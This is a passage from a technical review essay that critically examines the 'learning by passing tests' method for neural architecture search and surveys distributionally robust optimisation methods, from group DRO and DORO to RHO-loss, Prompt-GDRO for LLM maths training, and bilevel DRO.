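| Test only | 17.54 ± 0.07 | 2.75 ± 0.03 |
| Full LPT | 16.28 ± 0.10 | 2.72 ± 0.07 |

The CIFAR-10 differences are too small to mean much. On CIFAR-100, a tester that only looked for hard pictures gave worse results than no tester. Du and colleagues blame the outliers and wrong labels among the hardest pictures.

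But this ablation also removed the tester's encoder and creator and had the difficulty-only tester set a separate selection weight for every picture, so a single mislabelled picture could dominate the test far more easily. The damage might come from these separate weights and not from the missing meaningfulness term.

The experiments on $\lambda$ are a cleaner trial because they keep the encoder and the creator and change only how much meaningfulness counts. Using P-DARTS and 5,000 held-out pictures, Du and colleagues found that the error fell as they raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5, then rose as they increased it further. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for $\gamma$, the weight of the test in the tester's training. Setting either $\lambda$ or $\gamma$ to zero switches off the meaningfulness term, so both series of experiments start with a tester that optimizes only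 for difficulty. In both, the error falls once meaningfulness has some effect.

Results also got worse at the other end, when a large $\lambda$ let meaningfulness outweigh difficulty. This is the paper's best evidence that difficulty itself helps. Du and colleagues' ablations didn't include a run without the difficulty term, which would have tested this directly. Much of LPT's gain could therefore come from choosing clean, informative validation pictures, whether or not they are hard for the learner.

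Xie and colleagues also report two different errors for full LPT on CIFAR-100, 16.28% in their main results and 17.18% in their ablations, although they describe both set-ups as using P-DARTS, a ResNet-18 encoder, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ both set to 1. The revised LPT paper gives 16.28% in both places but leaves the figures for the reduced versions unchanged.

One possible explanation is that $\gamma$ was tuned, since Xie's book-length version of *Skillearn* sets it to 0.5 for P-DARTS on CIFAR-100. If 17.18% was the result with $\gamma$ at 1, the revised table compares a tuned version of LPT with untuned versions of its parts. The order of the results is the same either way, with difficulty alone worst, but at 17.18% LPT's lead over plain P-DARTS would be 0.31 points instead of 1.21.

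Du and colleagues also conclude that a stronger tester helps the learner more, but a larger tester clearly helped in only one of three cases. With second-order DARTS, switching the tester from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 lowered the CIFAR-100 error by 1.07 points. With PC-DARTS, the same switch lowered it by 0.07 points, less than the variation between runs, and with P-DARTS the error rose by 0.10 points.

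### Copied baselines and larger networks

DARTS− best illustrates the problem with copied baselines. Its published error on CIFAR-100 is 17.51%, but Du and colleagues got 18.97% when they ran it themselves. Adding LPT reduced the error to 18.28%, which is 0.69 points better than their own run but 0.77 points worse than the published result for DARTS− alone. On CIFAR-10, the error was 2.59% as published, 2.97% when re-run and 2.74% with LPT.

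The comparison with the re-run is fairer because both numbers come from the same researchers and equipment. The researchers also cut the training of DARTS+'s final networks from the original 2,000 passes through the data to 600, the same as for every other method in the comparison, so that longer training wouldn't give it an advantage.

If their set-up generally gave somewhat higher errors than other people's, copied baselines would make LPT look worse than it is. LPT did worse in two CIFAR-10 comparisons, with PC-DARTS and P-DARTS, and both used copied baselines. Re-running those baselines might have turned the losses into small gains. The 1.21-point gain with P-DARTS on CIFAR-100 is uncertain for the same reason, and its copied baseline has no standard deviation.

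Some of the gain may also come from larger networks. With second-order DARTS on CIFAR-100, the network has 1.8 million parameters without LPT, 2.1 million with LPT and the smaller tester, and 2.5 million with LPT and the larger tester. The error falls at each step, and extra parameters often help on a dataset with a hundred classes. LPT could still be responsible for this part of the gain, since a search can choose operations with more parameters. But it would then be correcting DARTS's tendency to pick operations with few or no parameters, and the improvement would have little to do with hard pictures.

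The strongest evidence is the PC-DARTS result on CIFAR-100, which neither chance nor network size explains well. The researchers ran the baseline themselves ten times, and LPT lowered the error from 17.96% to 17.04% while reducing the network from 3.9 million parameters to 3.6 million. With DARTS+, LPT lowered the error by 0.53 points and the network size from 3.8 million parameters to 3.7 million, but the baseline results varied more.

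### How much does architecture search help in the first place?

LPT changes only a network's design, so its possible benefit depends on how much accuracy varies between designs. Accuracy hardly varies between designs from the DARTS search space when they are trained on CIFAR-10.

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (NAS is short for neural architecture search), Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) trained 214 randomly chosen designs from this space in the standard way. Errors ranged from 2.44% to 3.82%, with an average of 2.97% and a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. Every CIFAR-10 result in the table above, with or without LPT, falls within that range. If the errors of the random designs follow a bell curve, roughly one design in ten would match or beat the 2.68% that second-order DARTS reached with LPT and the larger tester.

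Yang and colleagues also replaced the usual operations with a deliberately poor set that included plain 11×11 convolutions. Across 56 random designs, accuracy shifted by only 0.18 points. The hand-designed arrangement of the cells mattered more than the operations inside them, which leaves LPT very little room to improve results on CIFAR-10.

Chance alone can change accuracy by about as much as LPT does. Yang and colleagues trained 32 designs twice, changing only the random seed, and accuracy differed between the two runs by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39. Averaging ten runs removes most of this noise, so LPT's larger CIFAR-10 gains, such as 0.23 points over the re-run of DARTS−, probably aren't just luck in the final training. Its gain of 0.04 points over second-order DARTS could easily be luck.

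The search itself is partly random, and retraining a single design many times doesn't average out that randomness. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, ran DARTS four times from the beginning and got designs with errors of 2.77%, 2.92%, 3.00% and 3.05%. They retrained the best one with ten seeds and got an average error of 2.78%, close to the published 2.76%. So the usual figure for DARTS describes the best of several searches rather than a typical one.

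Du and colleagues don't say whether their ten runs repeated the whole search or only the final training. If they repeated the search, LPT's average is compared with the baseline's best attempt, which puts LPT at a greater disadvantage than it appears. If they retrained a single chosen design, the standard deviations don't measure how reliably the search finds a good one. In either case, the spread of 0.02 for the 2.68% result is surprisingly small, given how much changing only the seed moved accuracy in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

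Li and Talwalkar also built a simple alternative to DARTS. They trained a shared set of weights using a different random design at each step, used those weights to score thousands of random designs, and retrained the best ones from scratch. This reached an error of 2.85%, with a standard deviation of 0.08, in about the same computing time as their DARTS run. The resulting network was larger, at 4.3 million parameters against 3.3 million. Five further runs gave errors between 2.86% and 3.00%. DARTS was still slightly more accurate, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested. The random baseline in the original DARTS paper tried only 24 designs and had an error of 3.29%.

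A related problem arises when LPT moves from the small search network to the large final one. Yang and colleagues compared 32 designs built with 8 cells and with 20, the same change of depth that LPT makes, and some moved by as many as 18 places in the ranking. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.54, which means that about 77% of pairs kept the same order, compared with 50% by chance. They take this as evidence that the best small network is often not the best large one. But changing only the seed preserved the order of about 74% of pairs, so much of the change in ranking may be noise between designs that are almost equally good.

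To separate the search from everything around it, Yang and colleagues compared each method's accuracy with the average accuracy of random designs from the same space:

$$RI = 100\times\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{method}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}$$

The comparison covered eight methods on five image datasets, using eight searched and eight random designs each time. DARTS beat the random average by 0.32% on CIFAR-10 and 0.23% on CIFAR-100, but fell 0.13% below it on a small dataset of sports photographs. P-DARTS was the only method that beat random designs on all five datasets, by 0.52% on CIFAR-10 and 1.20% on CIFAR-100. The training recipe mattered more than the search method. Moving from the plainest recipe to the most elaborate one added over three points on CIFAR-10, while the best search added 0.69.

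LPT's gains on CIFAR-100 are large by comparison. With P-DARTS, it cuts error from 17.49% to 16.28%. That is a 1.47% relative improvement in accuracy, which is more than P-DARTS's lead over random designs in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The result would be impressive if it held up, but it's the one affected by both the copied baseline and the discrepancy in the ablations.

Du and colleagues' tables contain no random designs, so we can't tell how much of the 20.58% error is due to an unusually poor starting point. If the search had partly collapsed, it could have left a lot of room for improvement, and almost any change that disturbed it might have helped.

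*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) had already recommended two baselines. Random sampling draws one design and keeps it, which measures the quality of the search space. Random search evaluates many randomly drawn designs and keeps the best. It is a competitor to the new method, so it should get the same computing time. A comparison with DARTS alone shows that LPT improves on DARTS, but not whether using the extra computing time to try more designs would have worked better.

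Random designs don't do this well everywhere. In *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), random search on NAS-Bench-101, a different collection of designs, reached an average accuracy of 93.66% after training 2,000 designs, while the best available design had 94.18%. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that random search is surprisingly strong in many cases but does poorly in some large spaces. But *Neural Architecture Search in operational context* (2021), which used DARTS to design networks for remote-sensing images, found that randomly chosen operations performed about as well. LPT's weak results on CIFAR-10 are therefore better evidence about the DARTS space than about hard tests in general. A space whose designs vary more in quality would better show whether a tester helps.

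### What the experiments left out

The experiments evaluate LPT by its average error on a fixed set of pictures, even though the case for LPT is that such an average can hide a model's weaknesses. The paper's main text doesn't report accuracy on hard cases separately, on corrupted images, or on pictures from a different source.

The average error gives some evidence about difficult pictures, because a network can lower it only by correcting more of the baseline's mistakes than it introduces. But the corrected pictures could all be borderline cases, and the network could still misclassify the hardest ones as often as before. Du and colleagues could easily have checked this by grouping the test pictures by how often ordinary DARTS networks misclassify them and comparing the error in each group. If LPT works for the reason they give, its advantage should be greatest in the harder groups.

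The experiments also don't measure whether the tests get harder. A simple check would be to save an early copy of the learner and give it the later tests. If its error keeps rising, the tests are getting harder. If its error stays flat, the tester may only be changing which pictures it selects.

Because of that possibility, the most important missing control is a tester that chooses at random, redrawing the selection weights at every step without using the learner's mistakes. Randomly changing the validation set adds noise to the search, which sometimes helps optimisation by moving it out of poor solutions. It also keeps the design from fitting one set of pictures too closely. If random tests improved results as much as LPT's tests do, the difficulty of the tests would not explain the improvement, and the encoder, the creator and the meaningfulness term would be unnecessary.

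The difficulty-only result makes this control more valuable. It suggests that choosing the wrong pictures can do harm, so doing better than the difficulty-only tester is weaker evidence for the method than doing better than a random one.

### Later uses

Most of the later evidence for LPT comes from its inventors. The experiments in *Skillearn* are largely the original ones, and the book-length version reprints them alongside case studies of other study habits, such as self-explanation and learning by teaching. The case studies extend the analogy with human learning but don't test LPT again. No independent group appears to have repeated the CIFAR experiments.

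LPT has been used in at least one medical task, classifying skin lesions. Researchers combined it with DARTS, P-DARTS and PC-DARTS, and reported better results than with those searches alone on HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion images, and on a second set labelled benign or malignant. This is a more natural use for the method than CIFAR-10, because an average can be misleading about rare and easily confused lesions. But the study applied LPT to a new task rather than replicating earlier results, and an improvement in overall accuracy would still not show which cases improved.

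The difference between errors of 2.76% and 2.68% on CIFAR-10 has little practical value today. When LPT appeared, large networks pretrained on hundreds of millions of other pictures already had errors below 1%. Those networks were far bigger and had far more data, so comparing them with LPT isn't a fair test of the method. But given their results, the LPT experiments matter mainly for what they can show about choosing tests.

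Better tools are now available for that purpose than the ones Du and colleagues used. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) collects benchmarks that record or predict how well designs perform, which lets researchers simulate many experiments on an ordinary processor. LPT would still have to train its learner and tester during the search, but anyone repeating it in a search space that these benchmarks cover could look up each final design's accuracy instead of training the design for 600 passes. That would make it practical to run dozens of searches with LPT's tester, a random tester and no tester, and compare the results.

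## When does concentrating on the hardest examples help?

Picking the hardest tests from a bank is a case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the worst mix of data it might meet instead of the mix in its training set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to statistics, operations research and control theory. In symbols, the problem is

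$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{d\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,d)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers, and $Q$ is a distribution that sets how often each example $d$ appears. The permitted set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution the designer wants to guard against. If it contains only the original data distribution, this is ordinary training on the average loss.

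LPT's difficulty term has this form, because dividing each selection weight by the sum of all the weights gives a distribution over the bank. A tester that can set every weight separately has the largest possible permitted set of distributions, and its worst case puts all the weight on the single hardest picture. This is why only a mislabelled cat remained in the four-picture example. Most DRO methods use a smaller set.

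### The worst fraction and the worst group

One way to shrink the set is to let the tester concentrate on any subset containing at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. The objective is then the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Another way is to divide the data into groups beforehand and let the tester change only each group's weight. A weighted average of group losses can't exceed the largest of them, so the tester can always maximize the loss by putting all the weight on the worst group.

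Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of the data and 1.0 on the other 10%. Its average loss is 0.19 and its worst-group loss is 1.0. The losses on the worst 10% of examples also average 1.0, and those on the worst 20% average 0.55.

A second model has losses of 0.2 and 0.4. Its average loss is slightly worse, at 0.22, but its worst-group loss is lower. Ordinary training selects the first model and DRO selects the second. The second model does better in use if the hard group makes up more than a seventh of the cases, or if mistakes on that group do more harm than other mistakes. Otherwise, DRO has produced a worse model.

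The worst-fraction objective can be used without knowing which examples belong to which group. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO* that if the smallest group makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss is at least as high as the average loss of any group. Reducing this worst-case average therefore lowers an upper bound on every group's loss. The drawback is that the worst 10% of examples may just be the 10% with the worst labels, rather than a useful group.

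### What worst-group training gains

The best evidence for DRO comes from tasks with a shortcut that usually gives the right answer. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used three such tasks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In Waterbirds, made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show one on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the model predicts hair colour, and blond men appear in only 1,387 of 162,770 pictures. In MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction.

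An ordinary network classified 97.3% of the Waterbirds test pictures correctly, but only 60.0% in its worst group. Switching to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points, but did not improve it on CelebA and barely improved it on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe this as no improvement in general. The networks were large enough to classify nearly every training example correctly, including those in minority groups. The training loss was therefore close to zero in every group, so changing the group weights had little effect. The networks had memorised the few waterbirds on land without learning to recognise new ones.

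Group DRO worked once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by ending training early or by penalising large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times more heavily than usual. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Task | Ordinary training, to convergence | Group DRO, to convergence | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
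|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

On Waterbirds, stopping early without DRO led to very poor accuracy on the minority. A network that can't fit every picture will do badly on some, and with ordinary training those are the 56 minority pictures, which hardly affect the average. With DRO, the network instead loses a little accuracy on other pictures. In these runs, its average accuracy was about 0.5 to 3 percentage points lower than with ordinary training stopped early.

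A simpler method gives small groups more weight from the start and uses no tester. With careful tuning, it reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 91.4% for DRO. But on the worst MultiNLI group it reached only 64.8%, below ordinary training, while DRO reached 77.7%. Small groups aren't always the hardest, and fixed weights can't adapt when other groups are harder.

Sagawa and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for changing the weights during training. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the DRO solution is also an optimal solution under some fixed weighting. Neural networks' losses aren't convex, so such a weighting may not exist for them. In their two-example illustration, DRO reduces the worst loss to 0.6, while training to the optimum under any fixed weights leaves it at 1.0. This is a good argument for a tester that keeps responding to the learner.

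LPT largely avoids the problem of vanishing losses during its search, because the learner's weights are never trained on the bank. The bank's pictures are held out, so the loss on them already includes the damage from memorisation. Sagawa and colleagues had to estimate that damage by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. On Waterbirds, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. But LPT's final network trains from scratch on the ordinary average loss, and nothing stops it from memorising its rare examples.

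### Why the weights fade in large networks

The same weakness affects any reweighting of training examples. Byrd and Lipton, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), gave one class up to 256 times the weight of another. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, the results were mostly indistinguishable from those of training without weights.

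A short calculation shows why. Let the margin $m$ measure how confidently a network gives the right answer. When $m$ is large, the usual classification loss is about $e^{-m}$, and giving the example a weight of $w$ changes this to

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 256 is thus equivalent to requiring an extra margin of $\ln 256$, or about 5.5. That matters when margins are around 2. But once a network has separated its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing every margin, and a constant 5.5 becomes negligible. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyze this effect rigorously in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and reached the same conclusion.

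Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large network weights restores part of the effect of weighting examples, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't. This makes example weights harder to choose, because the effect of giving an example a weight of 10 then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty.

In LPT, this limit applies to the tester. Its classifier trains on the test, and the slopes behind the meaningfulness term shrink as the classifier fits the pictures. The learner's losses on the bank don't shrink in this way, so in a long search the protection against bad tests could fade while the pressure towards hard ones stays strong. The 50 passes that Du and colleagues used may be too few for this to matter.

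### When the worst case picks the ordinary winner

A tester that can reweight every example separately may also fail by ranking models exactly as the ordinary error rate does. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this happens when the score counts mistakes and the tester can't drive the worst-case error to 100%.

For example, suppose a minority makes up 10% of the data. Classifier A gets 5% of all examples wrong, all in the minority, so it fails on half of that group. Classifier B gets 6% of all examples wrong, with the same error rate in the minority and the majority.

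| | Ordinary error | Error on the worst 20% of examples | Error in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| Classifier B | 6% | 30% | 6% |

A tester that can pick any examples collects a model's mistakes wherever they are. Every mistake counts the same, so this tester favors model A, which makes fewer of them. A tester that can only pick whole groups favors model B.

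Hu and colleagues point out that choosing a model's settings by worst-case error therefore selects the ones with the lowest ordinary error. An architecture is one such setting. If LPT scored the learner by counting its mistakes, and its tester could concentrate freely on some fixed fraction of the bank, the tester would not affect which architecture came out best.

LPT uses a graded loss, which distinguishes a near miss from a confident mistake, so the result doesn't apply exactly. But for graded losses and models with a single numerical output, Hu and colleagues show that any point where free reweighting settles is also one where ordinary training could settle if its loss function penalized large errors more heavily. Such a loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers without making it robust to a change in the mix of data.

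Their experiments support this. On Adult, one of eight datasets, ordinary training gave an ordinary error of 15.3% and an error of 30.4% under the worst shift in class proportions. Free reweighting left the worst-case error unchanged and the ordinary error at 15.4%. Weighting whole classes cut the worst-case error to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error to 18.7%. It gave a lower worst-case error than ordinary training on seven of the eight datasets. All the models were linear, so the results are limited evidence about deep networks, but these models avoid the vanishing losses that complicate Sagawa and colleagues' results.

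The remedy is to tie the weights together. LPT's encoder does this to some extent, though not in the "difficulty only" run. But in Hu and colleagues' method, a person chooses the groups after thinking about how the data might change. LPT's encoder forms its groups while learning to classify, and they may not match any change the network will face.

### Outliers

Zhai and colleagues found that worst-fraction training did worse than ordinary training on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Its accuracy also jumped up and down from one stage of training to the next, even though its loss fell steadily. They suspected that outliers were the cause, so they trained a model in the ordinary way and deleted the 200 training examples with the highest loss. They did this five times in all, which reduced the training set from 5,049 examples to 4,049. On the reduced set, worst-fraction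 training became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels then hurt ordinary training slightly and worst-fraction training badly.

The second half of the experiment is stronger than the first because the flipped labels are certainly wrong. The thousand deleted examples may include people whose outcomes were recorded correctly but were hard to predict, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't cleanly separate outliers from the other examples.

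Adding wrong labels to the earlier example shows how much harm they can do. Suppose 88% of the examples have a loss of 0.1, 10% are hard and have a loss of 1.0, and 2% have wrong labels and a loss of 5.0. The worst 10% of examples then consist of all the wrong labels and most of the hard group, with an average loss of 1.8. The wrong labels account for 56% of this objective, although they are only 2% of the data.

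DORO, Zhai and colleagues' method, discards the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. With $\epsilon$ at 2%, it removes exactly the mislabeled examples here, and the objective returns to 1.0. With $\epsilon$ at 12%, it also removes the whole hard group, and the objective falls to 0.1. The user has to choose $\epsilon$ without knowing how many labels are wrong. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even at estimating an average from contaminated data.

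This limit applies fully to LPT, and holding data out makes it worse. A large network eventually memorises a mislabelled training example, so the loss on it falls to zero and a tester stops selecting it. LPT's learner never fits its weights to the bank. This arrangement stops LPT's weights from fading, but it also means that a mislabelled bank picture keeps its high loss, and so keeps being selected, for the whole search.

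### Choosing what the model can still learn

A high loss may mean that a model hasn't learned something yet, or that there is nothing to learn. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, separate the two with a second model, trained only on held-out data. Their method, RHO-loss, scores each training example by the difference between two losses:

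$$\text{score}(x,y)=L[y\mid x;\,\mathcal{D}_t]-L[y\mid x;\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{ho}}]$$

The first is the current model's loss after training on the data $\mathcal{D}_t$. The second is the loss of a model trained on held-out data $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ho}}$, which doesn't include the example. If that model also has a high loss on the example, the label is probably wrong, ambiguous or unpredictable. At each step, the method draws a large random batch and trains the current model on the examples in it with the highest scores.

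Here are the four pictures from earlier, with a fifth added and invented losses for the held-out model.

| Picture | Current loss | Held-out model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hard, correct label | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Mislabelled | 2.5 | 2.7 | −0.2 |
| Very unusual, correct label | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

With RHO-loss, the mislabelled cat drops from first place to last. Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on Clothing-1M, a set of over a million clothing pictures from the web, many with wrong labels. RHO-loss reached the target accuracy in one-eighteenth of the steps that random selection needed, and its final accuracy was 2% higher. It worked even though the held-out model was only 62% accurate, and they reused that model for 40 training runs across five architectures.

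The method saves less computation than the number of steps suggests, though, because it has to score many examples that it never trains on. Mindermann and colleagues estimate that scoring an example takes about a third as much computation as training on it. If the method keeps one example in ten, each step takes about 4.3 times as much computation as usual, so an eighteenfold reduction in steps becomes roughly a fourfold reduction in computation. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists two further uses of computation, training the held-out model and running it once over the whole training set, but a user can do both once and reuse the results in many runs. Extra machines can also do the scoring in parallel, so the reduction in time may be larger.

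RHO-loss handles outliers partly by giving rare examples low scores. Mindermann and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a rare example has few neighbours in the held-out data and learning it does little to lower the average held-out loss. But some rare examples matter, such as a picture of a baby in the road. In the last row of the table, that picture has a correct label and the highest loss, yet it scores lower than an ordinary hard example. LPT's meaningfulness term has the same bias because it also rewards whatever lowers an average. To protect a rare group, either method would need held-out data in which that group is common.

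### Prompt-GDRO

Reinforcement learning on maths problems with GRPO has a filter of this kind built in, because the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, whatever weight a tester gives that problem. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prompt-GDRO, which adds a group-based tester to GRPO. The bank held 14,100 maths problems, and the learners were Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

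The groups come from the learner's own record. For each problem, the tester tracks how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds, a measure known as pass@8, and sorts the problems into ten bins: below 10%, 10% to 20%, and so on. A problem changes bins only when its pass rate crosses a boundary by some margin, so that luck doesn't bounce it back and forth. The tester keeps a running average $S_b$ of the training loss in each bin $b$, with the latest batch counting for 12%, and converts it into a weight:

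$$\omega_b=\exp(0.65\,S_b)$$

It then multiplies the GRPO score of each attempt at a problem by the weight of the problem's bin, up to a cap of 15. It also limits the value of $S_b$ itself.

The exponential rule belongs to a family with "no-regret" guarantees. It is a much softer version of picking the worst group. Panaganti and colleagues prove that the matching objective exceeds the worst group's loss by at most $\ln B/\eta$, where $B$ is the number of bins and $\eta$ is the multiplier in the exponent. With ten bins and a multiplier of 0.65, this bound is about 3.5. At that multiplier, if two bins' losses differ by 1, the bin with the higher loss gets slightly less than twice the weight of the other.

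#### Which bins are hard?

The paper is inconsistent about which end of its scale is hard. By definition, bin 0 is the hardest because it holds the problems with the lowest pass rate. But one caption describes bin 0 as "solved tasks", and another describes bins 8 and 9, where the 8-billion-parameter model's problems end up, as "the hardest bins". The definition is the one to trust, because the discussion of how the weights move repeats it, and the training curves, which show problems leaving bin 0 as the models improve, make sense only if bin 0 is the hardest.

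Prompt-GDRO is supposed to focus on the worst-performing group, but early in training its weights lean towards bins with *higher* pass rates than the typical problem has. Later they concentrate on bins 6 to 8, where at least one of eight attempts succeeds 60% to 90% of the time.

Those problems are still hard. If attempts are independent, a 70% chance of at least one success in eight means that a single attempt succeeds about 14% of the time. During training, the learner makes four attempts per problem, which gives it a 45% chance of at least one success. For a problem in the middle of bin 0, that chance is 2.5%, so 39 times out of 40 the learner learns nothing from it under GRPO. The tester therefore favours problems that the learner usually gets wrong but sometimes gets right.

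#### Results

The first six rows of the table give average accuracy in percent over eight attempts per question, with plain GRPO before the arrow and Prompt-GDRO after it. The last row gives pass@8.

| Benchmark | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH 500 | 50.62 → 63.20 | 72.05 → 75.78 | 73.45 → 76.18 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 5.42 → 6.88 | 11.25 → 12.92 | 14.38 → 16.04 |
| AMC | 34.69 → 39.38 | 60.94 → 64.06 | 66.56 → 70.94 |
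| Minerva | 14.56 → 14.61 | 17.79 → 26.72 | 28.17 → 32.17 |
| Olympiad | 23.07 → 25.07 | 30.48 → 40.98 | 36.92 → 42.43 |
| GPQA | 26.39 → 29.29 | 35.54 → 40.88 | 42.25 → 43.81 |
| Pass@8 | 50.74 → 55.68 | 56.31 → 63.70 | 62.04 → 67.60 |

Panaganti and colleagues report relative pass@8 gains of 9.74%, 13.13% and 8.96%, which equal 4.9, 7.4 and 5.6 percentage points. All 18 benchmark comparisons favour Prompt-GDRO, which would be very unlikely if the tester made no difference to training. But the table uses each run's best checkpoint and gives no spread between repeated runs, so it's hard to know how much of any single gain to believe.

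It is also unclear whether difficulty causes the improvement. Multiplying the GRPO scores by weights that needn't average 1 changes the size of the training steps as well as their direction. Panaganti and colleagues note that the missing normalisation is absorbed into the step size, but their main comparison includes neither a plain GRPO run with matching step sizes nor a run with random weights on the bins. They also tried a second method, Rollout-GDRO, which leaves the weights alone and varies the number of attempts per problem between 2 and 12, with an average of 4. Its pass@8 scores were 56.14%, 62.27% and 67.75%, almost the same as Prompt-GDRO's, so any benefit from the tester can be achieved without reweighting.

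The loss formula also suggests that the tester gets only a weak signal of difficulty, unless the code feeds it something other than the printed loss. GRPO measures each score for a problem from the group's average, so the scores add up to zero. Just after sampling, the loss that feeds $S_b$ is the average of those scores with the sign reversed, plus a very small penalty for drifting from the original model. It is therefore close to zero for hard and easy problems alike. Differences appear only as the model changes between updates. Dividing by a bin's share of the batch, as the experiments did, can also raise a bin's score just because the bin is rare.

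The multiplication also leaves large groups with most of the influence. For the two groups from the start of this section, with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the worst-group formula with a multiplier of 0.65 gives the hard group 64% of the total weight. But multiplying each example's contribution by its group's weight gives the hard group only 17%, because the easy group has nine times as many examples.

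Only one small experiment measured the worst group directly. On the MATH benchmark, plain GRPO solved 33.92% of the problems in its worst group on the first attempt, a simpler form of group DRO solved 37.7%, and Prompt-GDRO solved 39.6%. The simpler version's weights narrowed to about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO's stayed spread over about 24. This supports spreading the weight over many difficult groups, although Panaganti and colleagues call it a "toy" study.

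### Learning how much to favour the worst group

Every method so far has a setting for how pessimistic to be: the fraction $\alpha$ in CVaR, the discard rate $\epsilon$ in DORO, the multiplier in Prompt-GDRO. The usual way to choose it is to train a model for each candidate value and compare them on validation data. In September 2026, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, turned the choice into part of the training. Their basic version is

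$$\min_{W,\theta,\eta\ge 0}\;\max_{p}\;\sum_g p_g L_g^{\text{val}}(W;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

where $W$ solves the inner problem

$$\min_{W'}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_g q_g L_g^{\text{tr}}(W';\theta)-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big\|q-\tfrac{1}{G}\mathbf{1}\Big\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W'\|^2$$

The group weights $q$ emphasise the worst of the $G$ groups in the training data, and the weights $p$ do the same for the validation data. $W$ is the network's last layer, $\theta$ is everything before it, and $\lambda$ discourages large values in both. In this method, $\eta$ controls how heavily $q$ is penalised for departing from equal weights. With group losses of 0.1 and 1.0, an $\eta$ of 1 puts 95% of the weight on the worse group, and an $\eta$ of 10 puts 54.5% on it. The outer problem adjusts $\eta$ to lower the loss on the worst validation group.

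A fuller version, Bi-HDRO, also allows for changes within a group. It shifts the network's internal representation of each example in the direction that increases the loss most, by up to a distance $\epsilon_g$ that it learns for each group. Shen and colleagues tested it on data where the minority group changes between training and testing. In their version of CelebA, all the blond men in the test set wear glasses, but nobody in the training or validation data does.

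| Method | CelebA, worst group | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 59.2 ± 0.1 | 34.8 ± 6.0 | 87.8 ± 1.4 |
| Earlier method with shifts inside groups (HDRO) | 72.4 ± 3.0 | 40.8 ± 3.1 | 88.0 ± 1.8 |
| Bilevel, no shifts inside groups | 77.0 ± 4.3 | 57.9 ± 5.1 | 79.1 ± 1.3 |
| Bilevel, distance and $\eta$ from a grid | 82.1 ± 2.5 | 57.9 ± 6.5 | 78.0 ± 3.4 |
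| Bi-HDRO, distances and $\eta$ learned | 82.8 ± 3.1 | 57.4 ± 2.0 | 78.5 ± 0.6 |

The figures are accuracies in percent over three runs, and CivilComments is a dataset for recognising toxic comments. The bilevel methods are much more accurate on the worst group, but their average accuracy on CivilComments is about nine points lower. Learning the settings was no more accurate than trying a grid of values, but it avoids training a separate model for every combination.

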